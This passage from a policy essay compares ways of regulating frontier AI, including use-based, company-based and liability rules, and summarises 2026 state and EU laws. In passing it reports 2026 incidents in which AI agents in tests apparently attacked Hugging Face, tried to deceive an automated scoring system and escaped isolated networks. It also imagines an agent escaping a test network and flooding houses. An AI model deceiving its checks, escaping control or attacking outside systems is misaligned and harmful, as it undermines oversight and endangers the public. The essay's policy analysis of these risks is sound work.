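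That example is better evidence against loose drafting than against use-based rules in general. A narrower law could cover only the final decision to refuse a loan or reject an applicant. Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that users cannot deal with some of the dangers. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a firm that buys access to it has little chance of noticing. The internal tests that went wrong in 2026 also involved no customers.

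On the other hand, rules about uses can cover a careless hospital or bank that relies on a weak system, which most rules aimed at the leading developers would not. Colorado passed such a law in 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems in employment, housing, credit, insurance and education, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

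### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies mainly because some risks are not features of any model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the systems meant to catch dangerous behaviour, or executives might quietly abolish a committee set up to restrain them. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a very capable agent and the other can supply unpublished details about pathogens. Anthropic's 11-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers is a real example of this kind of risk.

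As an illustration, they suggest a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier. A covered company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in anything it was training, storing or using. Regulators would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, which is difficult under model-based laws because developers constantly adjust and combine their models.

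Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, mentioning options from simple disclosure to the constant inspection and licensing that nuclear power stations face. Robinson wanted something close to the stricter option for OpenAI. Ball went to work at the White House after writing the paper and later took a post at OpenAI. OpenAI would be among the first companies covered, so the proposal is not an obvious favour to it.

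Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drugs to explain when it makes sense to regulate companies. American regulators approve individual drugs because drug development is slow and what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies.

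The comparison fits a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because its safety depends on what the staff do every day. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because the developer's procedures no longer matter much once the model is released.

Banking also shows that supervising a company doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes its problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. An AI regulator with excellent access to OpenAI in June 2026 might have learned about the agents' message board and still not have insisted that the company stop the test.

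### Small developers and published models

A company's spending is a poor guide to danger when a dangerous system is cheap to build. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for general models. A company could train many models at that lower threshold without spending anywhere near $1 billion.

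One of the two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a large developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as a single business, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't apply to a developer that really is small.

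Ball and Ramakrishnan take the other objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss most of the developers. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of lesser firms had such systems, a second set of company rules might cover them. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, probably with the help of the most advanced models.

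They argue that even in this world governments would still need special rules for the leading companies, whose systems would pose new or greater risks. That is probably right, but it makes entity-based regulation only part of the answer. The part they leave out could soon become urgent, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean either the most advanced models at a given moment or all models above a fixed level of risk. A spending trigger tracks the first group fairly well, but it can miss models in the second. A model that could help make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may be far behind the most advanced models and running on thousands of private computers.

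Model-based rules would not solve this either. A regulator could usefully forbid a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights, but after publication it would have to enforce any rule about the model against everyone who has a copy. Attacking a hospital with the model is already a crime and would remain one under use-based rules, but an AI law may not deter someone prepared to attack a hospital.

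### What the laws require in December 2026

The European Union and three American states now have laws aimed at the most advanced AI. All four laws use computing power as a criterion for when they apply, and all impose duties on companies.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model has "high impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or the European Commission designates it | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
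| California, SB 53 | Developer trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests | Publish a framework and model reports, register with the state, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
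| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two tests | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits required from 2028 |

The revenue test separates large developers from the rest. As National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, any developer of a model above the compute threshold has to report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but only the large ones have to register and publish a safety framework. Every three months, large developers will also have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This duty is important because the summer's worst incidents happened during tests.

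The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois's SB 315, settles some of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Its compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its revenue total includes companies under common control. But revenue is a stranger test than research spending, because a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover that laboratory once it spent the money.

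A developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations would escape all three state laws, however dangerous its model. The EU is better protected against this because its compute threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its test performance and number of users. But that flexibility makes it harder for a company to predict whether the law will cover its next model.

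Illinois defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's law, already in force in July 2026, uses the same categories.

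The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and is not known to have cost close to $1 billion, so it could qualify only as deception. OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to deceive an automatic scoring system, not the company. A regulator might win that argument, but a law meant to expose such attacks should not depend on the regulator winning.

Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest example of a duty that concerns the company rather than its models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything similar. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay must not depend on the result. The audit must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety rules. An auditor who checked this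 at OpenAI before July might have found that warnings were not reaching the people in charge.

However, an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the state's procedures and its own framework. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of the three state laws, because a company that promises little can easily comply with them. It is less fair to the EU Act, which requires companies to reduce the risks as well as describe them, although the Act leaves much room to argue about how much reduction is enough.

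The fines are also small for companies of this size. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same limits. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a "large" developer.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*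 (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

The American government has sometimes acted against particular models even without a federal law. ARI says that in June 2026 the government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Officials worried about one dangerous capability will naturally act against the model that has it. But ARI is right to want clear rules for such decisions, because a company cannot plan for an informal request, and nobody can easily tell whether officials have treated its competitors the same way.

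### Carelessness and dangerous activities

Courts deal with a version of the same dispute after an accident. *Negligence* depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, a person has to pay for harm from certain activities however careful they were, so liability depends on how dangerous the activity is.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, defines when an activity is "abnormally dangerous" and so subject to strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, proposes adding advanced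 AI to this category.

Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent can find flaws in industrial software. It isolates the test network, pays outsiders to check the isolation and has somebody watching all night. The agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about and escapes the network. It then reaches a water company's controls and opens a valve, causing a flood that does $20 million of damage to houses.

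Under negligence, the householders would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that physically separate computers would have cost $300,000 and cut the chance of such a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. They would have prevented $180,000 of expected damage (0.009 × $20 million), which is less than their cost, so the developer was not negligent and the householders would get nothing. If the night watchman had seen the agent leave the network and done nothing, the householders would almost certainly win.

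Under strict liability, the developer would pay the $20 million in both cases, provided the householders could show that its agent caused the flood. This could also deter it from running the test. With a 1 in 100 chance of a flood, each test has an expected liability cost of $200,000, so a developer that expects to gain only $150,000 would cancel it. Under negligence, it could take reasonable care, run the test and leave the householders with the risk.

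Porcaro thinks strict liability suits advanced AI because guardrails are bound to be imperfect, so some risk remains however careful the developer is. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree. It would also mean that victims did not need to use records the company controls to work out who ignored which warning. California's difficulty in getting information from OpenAI suggests how hard that could be for a householder.

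In a 1990 case about a railway tank car that leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. He reasoned that somebody's carelessness had probably caused the leak, and that if reasonable care can prevent such accidents, liability for negligence gives people enough reason to take it. He also wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. By the same reasoning, a court should ask whether running a model in a particular way is abnormally dangerous, not whether the model itself is. Millions of people use chatbots, and such common usage counts against calling the activity abnormally dangerous, but very few organisations let agents practise hacking with their safeguards off.

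Most of the incidents of 2026 support Posner's approach more than Porcaro's, since Anthropic, Google and Meta could have prevented theirs by checking an internet connection. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw, but OpenAI could have stopped the test after the June alert. The case for strict liability would be much stronger if agents kept escaping from developers who had taken every reasonable precaution.

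Another obstacle, Porcaro acknowledges, is that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for physical harm. The flood would qualify, but the theft of data from Hugging Face probably would not. State legislatures could extend the rule by statute, which Porcaro suggests they might find easier than writing detailed safety requirements.

Strict liability could also discourage tests that the public needs. If the test in the example would give the developer $150,000 of benefit and everyone else $100,000 worth of warning about dangerous flaws, it is worth running despite the $200,000 risk. The developer would still cancel it, because the developer would pay for all of the damage and receive only part of the benefit. Legislators could reduce this problem by subsidising safety tests or by limiting liability for tests that met a strict standard of isolation. Limiting liability would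 bring back the question of what counts as adequate care, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Neither rule works well for a catastrophe. A company with $50 billion that does $500 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so the threat of liability gives it no further reason to avoid harm beyond the first $50 billion. Small developers reach their limit much sooner. Porcaro's proposal could make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no host to share the liability.
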